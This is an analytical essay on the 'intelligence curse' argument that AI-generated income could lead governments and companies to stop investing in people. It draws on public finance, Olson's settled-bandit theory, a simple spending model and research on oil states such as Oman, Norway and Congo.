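Competition between developers does not necessarily spread the income widely. According to Hindustan Times, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Amazon and Google can therefore gain from Anthropic's success as shareholders and suppliers even while losing customers to it. Drago and Laine's claim that few players would control AI may be true of the industry as a whole even if no developer has a monopoly.

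### Does the argument need rent?

Premise 4 does not depend on AI income being a rent. People stop bringing in a return when AI does the work, even if fierce competition keeps AI companies' profits low. In the worked example, the government loses the tax on a $50,000 salary in all four cases. It can tax profits, land or sales instead, but paying to train another bookkeeper will not increase the revenue from any of these taxes. The argument requires income that does not depend on human labor, which can be an ordinary return on a data center or a rent.

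AI companies would have more power if they earned rent. A sole supplier that kept most of the $48,000 from each of millions of jobs could become richer than most governments. If competition passed that money to customers instead, it would be spread across many people and companies, and nobody would gain much power from it.

Whether AI income is a rent also affects how easily a state could pay for services. An oil well can't move abroad, and its owner will keep pumping as long as the price after tax is above the cost, so a government can tax a large part of the rent without reducing production. If a data center earned only a normal return, a heavy tax would discourage companies from building more. Monopoly would thus be more dangerous for the distribution of power, but its profits would also be the easiest for a willing government to tax and share.

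The commenter's objection is also weaker for states than for companies. A government that taxes the whole AI industry does not need any particular developer to stay ahead, as long as the winners remain in its territory. The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, so it could lose one of them and still have a large industry to tax. A small country that lived off a single developer would take a much bigger risk, and it might keep educating its people as insurance, just as oil states try to diversify.

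The argument most needs AI income to be independent of the population, but this is where it least resembles oil income today. An oil state can export most of what it produces, so it doesn't need prosperous customers at home. AI companies sell largely to other businesses, many of which ultimately depend on customers who earn wages. Nearly 12,000 organizations, for example, spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. If those wages disappeared, some of the demand for AI would disappear too. Drago and Laine expect that by then companies, states and rich individuals will be able to trade among themselves, but AI income wouldn't be independent of ordinary people until they did.

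### What would a government's accounts show?

Drago and Laine measure the curse by the shift in state revenue from taxes on people to taxes on AI companies and the firms that supply or use AI. They compare corporate taxes, which made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, with oil's share of revenue, which is 75% in Saudi Arabia and about 30% in Norway.

The figures are not fully comparable, because the 11.5% appears to be a share of tax revenue, while the oil figures are shares of all government revenue. The Saudi figure is also out of date. In 2024, oil provided about 757 billion of the Saudi government's 1,259 billion riyals in revenue, or roughly 60%. Norway's share rises and falls with oil and gas prices. The state pays its oil income into an investment fund and draws on the fund for its budget, so its spending in a given year does not depend on that year's oil income.

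A bigger problem is that corporate tax comes from every profitable company, including supermarkets and banks that employ many people, so the total can be misleading. In recent years Ireland has collected about a quarter of its tax revenue from companies, much of it from a handful of American multinationals. That is close to Norway's share, but AI was not the cause. Ireland attracts these firms partly through its educated workforce, so its government has a reason to keep its schools good even though the money arrives as corporate tax.

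The measure can also miss a real change. Suppose a government collects $12,500 in income and payroll taxes on the $50,000 salary. After AI replaces the employee, a 21% tax on profits, the American federal rate, brings in at most about $10,100, and only if the whole $48,000 becomes taxable profit in the same country. If the rent goes to a foreign chipmaker, the government gets almost none of it. If competition passes the savings to customers, there is no extra profit to tax, and the government can collect only sales taxes on what customers buy with the money. Tax revenue from wages could therefore disappear without corporate tax replacing it.

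US federal revenue does not yet show the shift that Drago and Laine describe. In the year to September 2025, the federal government got about 9% of its $5.2 trillion revenue from corporate income tax, down from about 11% the year before. More than 80% came from personal income tax and payroll taxes. A 2025 law that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately caused part of the fall in corporate tax. A company that spends heavily on AI chips therefore pays less tax in the short run, so the early stages of an AI boom can reduce corporate tax revenue.

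The AI industry's profits are also still small next to a large government's budget. A 21% tax on Nvidia's latest quarterly profit would raise about $14 billion, or roughly 1% of what the US federal government collects in three months. OpenAI expects to spend more than it earns for years, so it is unlikely to pay much corporate income tax soon. A government that lost its wage taxes today could replace only a small part of that revenue by taxing AI companies.

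The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages would be a more direct measure than the share that comes from companies. It would fall when people lost their earnings, whether the gains went to a monopolist, a foreign chipmaker or millions of customers. But it could also fall because a government chose to tax work less and AI more, which some people propose as a remedy. A country that taxed AI heavily to pay for its schools would look cursed by either measure, so it would also be necessary to check what the government spent on its people.

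## Why would states and firms stop investing in people?

A government that no longer collected taxes on wages could still spend its other revenue on schools. Drago and Laine's claim that it would spend less depends on a theory of why governments build schools. Economists worked out most of that theory long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Why would a selfish ruler build a school?

The economist Mancur Olson compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, so his victims stop producing much and there is soon little left to steal. A bandit who settles down, keeps rivals out and takes a fixed share each year collects more in total, because people still have a reason to work and save. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) traces the idea to Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but used his army against bandits. Most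 people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

The settled bandit also pays for public goods. Suppose he takes a third of all income. If spending $1 on a road raises national income by $6, he gets $2 back, so he builds it. He keeps spending until the last dollar raises national income by $3, of which he collects $1. He won't spend a dollar on a road that raises national income by only $2, although his subjects would gain from it. He is willing to spend more when his share of the country's income is larger.

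Schools can pay off in the same way. Suppose an extra year of schooling costs the state $15,000 and raises a person's earnings by $4,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 35%, the state collects an extra $56,000, although it waits decades for most of it. Courts bring in revenue because people invest more when they can enforce contracts, and roads do so by connecting workers and goods to markets. The theory does not require the ruler to be kind, and Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

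Self-interest doesn't guarantee good government even now. If a dictator expects to lose power soon, he gains more by confiscating property than by waiting to collect taxes on it, and he has little reason to build a school whose benefits are twenty years away. *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu, 2005) models a similar ruler, who can invest in public goods but also diverts money to himself. If the state is too strong, he sets taxes so high that they stifle the economy.

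If AI did all paid work, the extra year of schooling would still cost $15,000 but would not raise anyone's earnings, so the state would get nothing back. The state would still gain from some infrastructure and from stable government, although Drago and Laine say it would not. A company with a $10 billion data center needs electricity, roads, police and courts, and a government that taxes the company gains by providing them. The economic motive would disappear for spending that makes people more productive, such as education and much of health care, but not for spending that makes machines more productive. People near the data center might get a good road, while a remote village might not.

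The same motive leads rulers to protect people from violence. Olson's ruler forbids murder and maiming because his subjects pay him taxes, and he would lose this reason to protect them if they had no income to tax.

### Why would a company look after its staff?

Companies invest in employees when good ones are hard to replace. Suppose a software company loses $100,000 whenever a programmer leaves, counting recruitment and the months before her successor is useful. Free meals and family leave cost $10,000 a year per programmer and reduce her chance of leaving each year from 20% to 5%. That saves an average of $15,000 a year per programmer in turnover costs, more than the company spends on the benefits. If an AI system could do her job for $10,000 a year, the company would lose nothing if she left and would have no financial reason to offer the meals, the leave or any training.

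Henry Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day in 1914. High turnover explains the raise better than the common story that he wanted his workers to be able to buy his cars. Workers were quitting so fast that Ford had to fill each job several times a year, and the higher pay made them stay.

Companies would probably stop investing in people sooner and more completely than governments, because a company can end its relationship with people much more easily than a state can. A dismissed employee has little hold over her former employer beyond what labor law, a union or bad publicity gives her, while an unemployed citizen still lives in the country and can vote or riot.

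States and firms could start cutting back before AI can do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and individuals have less reason to develop a skill that they expect AI to acquire, so they put the money into AI, which brings automation closer. Schooling is especially vulnerable because it takes so long to pay off. A child who starts school in 2026 might work from 2044 to 2091. If wages disappeared in 2060, the state would collect taxes on them for only 16 of those 47 years. Few governments plan their schools this way, though, so students choosing a career and companies are likely to react first.

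### A small model of the ruler's choice

The following model, which is not Drago and Laine's, is only an illustration with invented numbers. Besides the tax motive, it considers how much power citizens have over the ruler and how much he needs the money for other things. The ruler chooses s, his spending per person, and five quantities affect his choice.

- t is the tax rate.
- k is the share of human skill that still earns income. It is 1 when people's skills earn what they do now and 0 when AI does all paid work.
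- a is the effect of spending on people's productivity.
- p is the political weight of citizens, meaning how much votes or security the ruler gains by looking after them.
- m is the value to the ruler of the last unit of money, which depends on what else he could do with it.

Spending s brings the ruler a benefit of (tka + p) × ln(1 + s) and costs him m × s. The logarithm means that the first units of spending do the most good. One more unit of spending adds (tka + p) / (1 + s) to his benefit and m to his cost, so he stops when the two are equal. His best choice is

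s = (tka + p) / m − 1,

or zero if that number is negative. The table uses a tax rate of 0.35 and a productivity effect of 100.

| Situation | k | p | m | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's skills still earn income | 1 | 10 | 1 | 44 |
| AI does the work | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| AI does the work and has made the state rich | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 49 |
| AI does the work and citizens have no political weight | 0 | 0 | Any | 0 |

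The drop from 44 to 9 is the intelligence curse. It leaves people with about a fifth of what they had, even though their political weight has not changed. In the third row, however, spending is higher than it was when people worked, because the ruler has so much money that he gives up little by spending it. Losing the economic motive is therefore not enough to cause neglect. (The formula holds the value of future taxes fixed while m varies, but this makes no difference here, since m changes only after the tax motive has gone.)

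Once k is zero, spending depends only on p and m. In this example, m has to fall below about 0.22 for people to do as well as before. If p is also zero, no amount of wealth helps them, because the ruler gains nothing by spending on them, even when he barely needs the money. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, urges governments to pass such taxes before they "lose all incentives to do so". In this model, that happens only if citizens have no political weight.

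The order of events also matters. Drago and Laine expect office work to go first, and they think growth fast enough to pay for a generous basic income will come only with general-purpose robots. Suppose k has fallen to 0.3 while m is still 1. Spending is then 19.5, less than half its original level, though it may later rise to 49. A government that had closed schools and dismissed teachers in the meantime could not quickly rebuild the school system.

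The model also treats p as independent of k, which may be too optimistic. If part of people's political weight comes from their ability to strike, they lose that part along with their jobs. If p fell from 10 to 4, spending in the second row would be 3.

Voters in a working democracy can replace a ruler as well as put pressure on him, so the theory of the settled bandit suggests that they would redistribute more if they lost their jobs. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority that earns its income in the market redistributes less than an autocrat would, because heavy taxes discourage production and so reduce the majority's own earnings. If wages disappeared, most voters would have few market earnings to protect, and they could gain by taxing the owners of AI as heavily as an autocrat would and keeping the proceeds. By this reasoning,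 the curse would affect such a country only if voters lost control of the government as well as their jobs.

### Would abundance make people cheap to look after?

A commenter on Drago's January post objected to the intelligence curse argument, saying that AI would make it much cheaper to give people a good life, so a few powerful people who cared a little might be enough to provide it. Laine has made a similar point, that people would need only a small share of a very rich economy.

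In the model, a little goodwill can be enough when m is low. Suppose citizens have no power, but the ruler's sympathy for them has the same effect as a political weight of 1. He spends nothing on them when m is 1, but 49 when m is 0.02.

However, wealthy rulers may still want more money. Olson notes that a ruler can spend far more than he could ever eat or wear. He thinks most of the cost of autocrats comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, though palaces such as Versailles were also expensive. Drago and Laine likewise argue that greed and competition have no natural limit, and that a state that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind its rivals. If an arms race raised m to 2, a ruler facing citizens with a political weight of 10 would spend only 4 on each of them.

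Rich countries spend a larger share of their income on welfare than poor ones do, which suggests that wealth makes governments more generous. But their citizens also pay more tax, and many can vote, so it is hard to tell how much of the generosity comes from wealth alone.

Abundance might not make everything cheap, either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Software and medical advice could become almost free while rent, heating and food became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment, as distinct from relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence over the economy. Cheap necessities could prevent absolute disempowerment, but people might still have no say in what the economy produced.

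Another commenter on Drago's post defended the people who run governments, writing that you generally can't pay a legislator $400 to kill someone who pays no tax and doesn't vote, and not only because the legislator fears prison. Someone replied that distance makes harm easier to accept, since most people would rather buy a $5 T-shirt made by a child on starvation wages than a $100 one made locally. The reply better explains how neglect would happen, because officials who would never hurt anyone in person can vote for a budget that closes a clinic.

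The first commenter also pointed out that some people are vegans even though animals have no power over them. But the sympathy of a minority has not protected most animals. People still kill tens of billions of farm animals a year because they gain from using them. People without jobs might be safer, since nobody would gain much by harming them, but they would be in danger if they lived on land that someone wanted for a solar farm.

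### What about people who already pay little tax?

For most retired people k is already close to zero, yet governments pay them pensions. Pensions have some economic purpose, because the promise of one gives people a reason to work and pay contributions. Workers also expect to grow old, so they may support pensions before they need them. The money still comes largely from wages. The American pension system, Social Security, relies on payroll taxes, and Drago and Laine cite a forecast that its reserves will run out in 2033. Pensions are therefore good evidence that a state will support people who no longer work while others still work, but weaker evidence of what it would do if nobody worked.

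People with lifelong disabilities are a better test of goodwill, since many never earn a wage and they make up a smaller share of voters. Rich countries support them, but often less generously than retirees. In the United States, Supplemental Security Income, which supports disabled and elderly people with very little income, pays an individual a federal benefit of at most about $1,000 a month. The average retired worker gets about twice that from Social Security. Part of the gap reflects retirees' past contributions, but it also suggests that people do worse when they must rely mostly on goodwill.

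Children will pay taxes for decades but cannot vote. In 2021, the United States temporarily expanded its tax credit for families with children, and child poverty fell to 5.2% by the Census Bureau's supplemental measure. Congress let the expansion lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. Other pandemic aid ended around the same time, so the credit doesn't explain the whole change, and parents can vote in their children's interest. Still, the prospect of future tax revenue did not persuade Congress to keep the expansion. In democracies, people's political influence may already matter more than the economic return on investing in them. If so, losing the economic motive would do less damage than Drago and Laine suggest.

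### Who would pay for human teachers?

Even if parents still wanted human teachers, someone would have to pay the teachers. If a teacher earns $60,000 a year and has a class of 20, each child's share of the salary is $3,000, before the cost of the building. Parents who had lost their wages could pay this only from savings, investments or government support. A government that wanted children taught at the lowest cost could offer an AI tutor instead. Drago and Laine are therefore right that demand for human teachers would not fund schools, and they apply the same reasoning to anything else people would have to buy with income they no longer had.

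The intelligence curse argument is less convincing where it depends on the state having no reason to fund schools. Governments have had reasons to fund them besides raising tax revenue. Prussia ordered compulsory schooling in 1763, when most of its people were peasants, partly to make them pious and obedient. Schools also provide childcare, and voters expect them to exist. A democracy might keep its schools because parents demanded them, and a dictatorship might keep them to teach loyalty, but in either case the schools might not teach children what they needed to become independent.

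### Don't companies need customers?

Companies that replaced all their workers would also lose the customers who used to spend those wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might go ahead even if their executives foresee this loss.

In their model, several identical companies sell to the same market, and each decides how much of its staff to replace. Suppose there are ten companies, an employee earns $50,000, and AI can do her job for $15,000. Replacing her saves her employer $35,000. If she finds no other income and would have spent her whole salary in this industry, the ten companies together lose $50,000 in sales, so the industry is $15,000 worse off even after the savings. But her employer bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or $5,000, so it gains $30,000. Each company gains by automating regardless of what the others do, so they all automate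 and end up poorer than if they had all kept their staff.

With less extreme assumptions, companies gain from some automation but still automate too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. If competition is intense and each further job is harder to automate, companies automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits. A monopolist would avoid this because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

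Falling wages reduce the problem but don't remove it, and more capable AI can make it worse, because each company automates to win customers from rivals that are doing the same. However, the model measures what customers spend, not how many goods they buy. If AI makes products cheaper, customers with less money might still be able to buy more.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas take recent layoffs as a sign that fear of losing customers is not holding companies back. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Executives have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so his explanation is weak evidence about what AI can do. The layoffs do suggest that fear of losing customers did not stop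 at least one large employer.

Owners' spending could replace some of the lost demand. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) examines the same problem in a local economy. Spending by owners changes how much automation at one company hurts the others, but the harm remains as long as owners don't spend a larger share of their income locally than workers do. The harm can disappear if displaced workers quickly find other jobs nearby, but not if they find jobs elsewhere, because they take their spending with them.

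Drago and Laine argue that the economy could eventually do without ordinary customers. They expect café chains and marketing firms to fail while landlords and energy companies grow richer by selling to those who still have money. Governments would buy what they needed to control territory. Rich individuals might want to colonize Mars, excavate the oceans or live in luxury, and all of them would pay to protect their position. A mine could sell metal to a robot maker, which could sell robots to a chip factory, which could sell chips to an army, all without ordinary households buying anything.

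An economy can grow even as ordinary households spend less, because money that no longer goes to workers goes to owners, who can spend or invest it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If output grew tenfold while ordinary households' spending fell by half, their share would drop from about 70% to about 3.5%. Rulers have directed huge amounts of work toward their own ends before, as the pyramids show, but they needed laborers to do it.

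An economy in which companies could live by selling to one another and to the rich would be hard to reach, because until then the owners of supermarkets, banks and apartment buildings would lose money whenever households did. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, no company gains by limiting its automation alone, but all of them gain if they all do. Businesses that depend on consumers would therefore have reason to support a law that restrained all of them, or payments that kept their customers solvent. The companies selling AI would have reason to oppose the restraint, and their side would grow stronger as a larger share of sales went to companies rather than households.

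## What do resource-rich states show?

Governments funded mainly by oil are the closest real example of rulers who do not depend on their people's work. Drago and Laine use them in *The Intelligence Curse* as evidence that such rulers neglect ordinary people. Economists and political scientists have studied oil states for more than fifty years, and their findings only partly support the comparison.

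### Three claims with one name

The phrase "resource curse" covers three claims, about economic growth, democracy and government spending on people. Only the claim about spending directly tests Drago and Laine's mechanism. The claim about democracy bears on whether people could resist neglect. The claim about growth matters least, because Drago and Laine expect an AI-run economy to be enormously productive and worry about who will benefit.

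A country can have one of these problems without the others. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Brock Smith (2013) studied countries that first became resource-rich through major discoveries after 1950. Once extraction began, average income typically rose and stayed higher. Education levels also rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened. The gains in education and health count against a general rule that resource wealth leads governments to neglect their people. However, Smith did not measure government spending, and families with higher incomes may have paid for some of these gains themselves.

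Results also depend on how researchers measure resource wealth. Suppose two countries each extract $1,000 of oil per person, and the rest of the economy produces $1,000 per person in the first and $49,000 in the second. Oil makes up half of national income in the first country and 2% in the second. The first looks more dependent on oil because it is poorer, so a link between dependence and poverty is weak evidence that oil causes poverty. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a blog post from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte that separates resource abundance from resource dependence. They found that countries with abundant resources tend to have more growth and better institutions, and they argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources.

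### Would a ruler with oil buy loyalty or neglect his people?

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace rentier state theory to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He defined a rentier state by the payments its government received from abroad, mainly for oil. Producing the oil had little to do with the rest of the economy. Such a government could expand without taxing its citizens. Mahdavy concluded that this made the government more independent of its citizens and gave it more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

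In the 1980s, Hazem Beblawi, Giacomo Luciani and others described the oil monarchies of the Middle East as states that mainly handed out money instead of collecting it. They treated generous welfare as an almost automatic result of oil, because rulers used welfare to keep the population quiet. Terry Lynn Karl similarly argued that oil had helped to end military rule in Venezuela and then kept its democracy stable for decades. Spending did not always buy enough support. Iran's Shah had plenty of oil money but no alliance with any social class that could have sustained him, and he fell in 1979.

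Drago and Laine take the term "rentier state" from this literature, but the scholars who wrote it mostly expected rulers to buy people's consent rather than abandon them. But as Eibl and Hertog point out in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), these scholars never explained in much detail why a ruler would share money he could keep.

Researchers who built formal models of the ruler's choice generally predicted neglect. A ruler with oil gains less from a productive population, and he may fear that educated people will demand power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, work out what happens when such a ruler faces a revolt. In slightly simplified notation, his revenue is

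R + t × N × f(g),

where R is income that needs no work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid, t is the tax rate, N is the number of taxpayers, and f(g) is what each of them produces when the ruler provides public goods g. These goods include free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly. They make people more productive, but they also help rebels to organize.

If closing newspapers and banning meetings would prevent a revolt but cut taxable income by a fifth, a government that collects 100 in taxes and has no oil would lose 20. One that gets 90 from oil and 10 from taxes would lose only 2, so it can afford the crackdown, while the government without oil has more reason to make concessions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that the data fit this reasoning. Under revolutionary pressure, governments with oil or aid money reduced public goods and were more likely to become more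 authoritarian, while those without it provided more public goods and became more democratic.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog ask why some oil states are generous to their people and others are not. They begin with two countries that had similar resource income per person, each ruled for decades by one autocrat.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rents per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 a year | Just over $8,000 a year |
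| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which began producing oil on a large scale only in the mid-1990s, about thirty years after Oman discovered oil. It therefore had little money to spend for most of the period in the table. But after some fifteen years of oil wealth, which President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept, its children were still more likely to die than those in the average sub-Saharan African country, even though most countries in the region were far poorer.

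Oman's own history is better evidence because the country had oil before and after its government became generous. Sultan Said, who ruled when companies found the oil, refused to share the income and stalled the few school and health projects he had begun. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." He allocated 75% of his 1968 budget to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

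A rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. Three years later its leaders adopted Marxism and the goal of liberating the whole country, and in 1969 a second group began organizing discontented young people across Oman. When that group attacked the armed forces in the north in 1970, Said's son Qaboos and his British backers deposed the sultan. By 1971, government spending had more than doubled, from 20.6 million to 46 million rials, and it grew by another 70% in 1972. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of that year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Defense and security still took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975.

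Eibl and Hertog found in British diplomats' confidential reports that both Qaboos and the British thought development was necessary to prevent a revolution. Said had behaved much as Drago and Laine would predict of a ruler who didn't need his people's taxes. In the earlier model of the ruler's choice, oil lowered m, the value of more money to him, but spending on people hardly changed until the rebels raised p, their political weight.

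Oman's policy changed when its ruler did, which makes the cause less certain. Qaboos had complained in private as early as 1966 that his father ignored the people, so he might have spent more even without a rebellion. British advisers also had unusual influence. But Eibl and Hertog find that other Arabian monarchies, including some without a colonial presence or a palace coup, expanded welfare quickly after similar threats.

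### Do threats explain generosity elsewhere?

To test the idea worldwide, Eibl and Hertog used ratings, from 0 to 4, of how seriously mass movements outside normal electoral politics threatened each government. They counted a country as threatened from the first year its rating reached 3. They separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from separatist ones, since a national school program is unlikely to satisfy people who want independence. Countries counted as oil-rich if they consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents.

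They then estimated how each threatened country would have developed without the threat. They used a statistical method to identify trends that unthreatened countries share, measure how closely the threatened country followed each trend before the threat, and project its path from there. The estimated effect is the difference between the projection and what happened. The table gives the average effects over the next 15 years, as reported in *From Rents to Welfare*. The equality scores run from 0, where at least 75% of people lack access to good basic services, to 4, where fewer than 5% lack it.

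| Country and threat | Secondary school enrollment, percentage points | Education equality | Health equality | Threatened countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich, movement seeking central power | +15.0 | +0.22 | +0.25 | 9 to 16 |
| Oil-rich, separatist movement | +0.4 | +0.36 | +0.06 | 4 or 5 |
| Oil-poor, movement seeking central power | −0.5 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 13 to 16 |
| Oil-poor, separatist movement | −5.5 | −0.12 | +0.05 | 6 or 7 |

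Only oil-rich countries facing a movement that sought central power made statistically significant gains on all three measures. Oil-rich countries facing separatists made a significant gain only in education equality. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil lets a government pay for both soldiers and schools instead of having to choose between them.

The estimated effect on enrollment is large but comes from only nine countries, and the gain of a quarter of a point on the equality scales is modest. Education equality rose most in oil states that faced separatists, which the theory does not predict, although this figure comes from only five countries. The effect also appears only for left-wing movements, perhaps because religious and fascist ones did not demand redistribution. When Eibl and Hertog replaced oil with other minerals or foreign aid, the effect disappeared. Those sources bring in much less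 money, so its absence may not mean much, but it is a reason for caution about extending the result to income from AI.

This finding seems to conflict with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, in which oil-rich governments respond to revolt by cutting public goods, but the two teams emphasize different goods. A government can ban meetings and censor newspapers while it builds clinics, and Eibl and Hertog find that physical repression rose after threats of every kind. People in such a country would be healthier and better schooled, but they would have less freedom to object if the government later cut these services.

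Drago and Laine argue that threats of revolt will not solve the intelligence curse, because the incentive to neglect people remains, a regime can return to repression once the danger has passed, and AI will let states detect and defeat nearly any uprising. The first objection is odd, because in their own theory a threat to a ruler's power is one of the two reasons he invests in people. The second fits Oman poorly. Its left-wing movements had almost vanished by the end of the 1970s, yet the government has kept up generous services ever since. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programs are hard to withdraw because cuts give opponents something to rally around. When Omanis protested in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs, so he evidently still thought unrest was possible. The third objection is by far the strongest, because a state that could defeat nearly any uprising would lose the fear that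 has kept these programs going.

Drago and Laine also quote Eibl and Hertog to explain why many oil states leave their people in poverty. In the quoted passage, Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich regimes to form narrow, kleptocratic coalitions unless something threatens them. They take this assumption from earlier models and state that they did not test whether unthreatened oil states provide less welfare than states without oil.

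Most studies that compared resource-rich countries with others found worse health and education in the resource-rich ones, but many of them adjusted for national income, which is misleading because oil itself raises income. For example, they would compare an oil state with an income of $30,000 per person to a country that reached $30,000 through manufacturing, probably with an educated workforce. A fairer comparison would be with the same oil state if it had never found oil, when its income might have been $5,000. Eibl and Hertog cite Cotet and Tsui (2013) and Pineda and Rodríguez (2010) as avoiding this error, and both studies found that resources improved human development. Nobody has shown that oil makes governments neglect their people on average.

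### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

There is better evidence that oil helps autocrats. Michael Ross began the modern debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries whose fuel exports were large relative to their economies scored lower for democracy, even after he adjusted for other differences. But Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and no researcher can adjust for all of them.

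Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data that go back as far as 1800. If oil harmed democracy, a country should have become less democratic as its resource income grew. Only eight of the 53 resource-reliant countries they studied fit this pattern. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no resource curse in their statistical tests.

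Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that most of those two centuries contain almost no relevant evidence. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the oil fields or renegotiated the contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Andersen and Ross therefore expected oil to start protecting autocrats around then.

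The data fit this expectation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. The ratio rises to about five if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers. Comparing each country with its own past had hidden this difference, because oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, though much more slowly than the rest of the world.

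The estimated effect is not very large, and its size depends on the assumed start date. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if oil started to matter in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it started in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because they average over all countries, and other research finds that oil prolongs autocracies but has no average effect on existing democracies.

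Smith and Waldner doubt there is a general effect even among autocracies. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, those in the Middle East have remained autocratic, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have gone in different directions. Smith and Waldner argue that any political curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it may partly reflect which states survived.

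Smith and Waldner argue in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) that oil probably helped some tiny Arabian monarchies become independent states instead of parts of larger ones. Qatar therefore appears in the data as an autocracy with oil, but a similar sheikhdom without oil may not appear. Several sultanates around Aden, for example, had no oil industry and disappeared into South Yemen in 1967. If the monarchies with oil survived and those without it did not, oil will seem to cause monarchy even if it has no effect on how any country is governed. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a political resource curse.

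Other specialists remain convinced that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and considers the evidence robust. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* makes the corresponding claim about falling production in its title. If that claim is right, AI would be worse than oil in this respect, because it would not run out, so its depletion would not free people from a regime that depended on it.

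Democracies seem to cope better with resource wealth. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that experienced an oil shock with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. In most cases the oil country ended up less democratic than its comparison group, but countries that had been highly democratic beforehand suffered no harm. Because the study covered only 12 countries, the result for highly democratic ones must rest on a handful of cases.

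Oil and coal may still weaken democracy somewhat in a rich country. Smith and Waldner describe research by Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe (2008) on American states since the late 1920s. States with more oil and coal income had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, with larger winning margins and more votes for incumbents. Private companies owned these resources, but politicians could still benefit without controlling the income directly. An American government that taxes private AI companies would be more like these states than like Saudi Arabia. But less competitive elections are a much milder problem than the end of democracy.

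### Congo, Norway and Saudi Arabia

The Democratic Republic of Congo, with which Drago and Laine begin their account of the resource curse, is a poor example of a state that grew rich without its people. Its $24 trillion of minerals are still in the ground, and they bring in no revenue until someone mines them. The government collects only around $100 per person a year in total, and Drago and Laine attribute about a third of its revenue to mining. That is perhaps $35 per person, compared with resource rents of more than $8,000 per person in Oman. Even an honest and generous government could not have ended poverty with that amount.

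War is another explanation for Congo's poverty, and the World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote lists it first. They could reply that minerals helped to cause the wars. Lei and Michaels found in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?* that such discoveries raise the incidence of internal conflict by about 5 to 8 percentage points, with larger effects in countries that had recently had a war or a coup. War may also make a country more dependent on mining, since fighting drives out farms and factories and leaves mining as one of the few industries still working. Even if minerals did help to cause the wars, a war over mines is not an example of a secure government neglecting its citizens because it doesn't need them.

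By Drago and Laine's figures, oil makes up about the same share of Norway's state revenue as mining does of Congo's. Yet Norway has one of the highest standards of living in the world and has saved more than $300,000 per person in its oil fund. The share of revenue from resources therefore can't explain the difference between the two countries.

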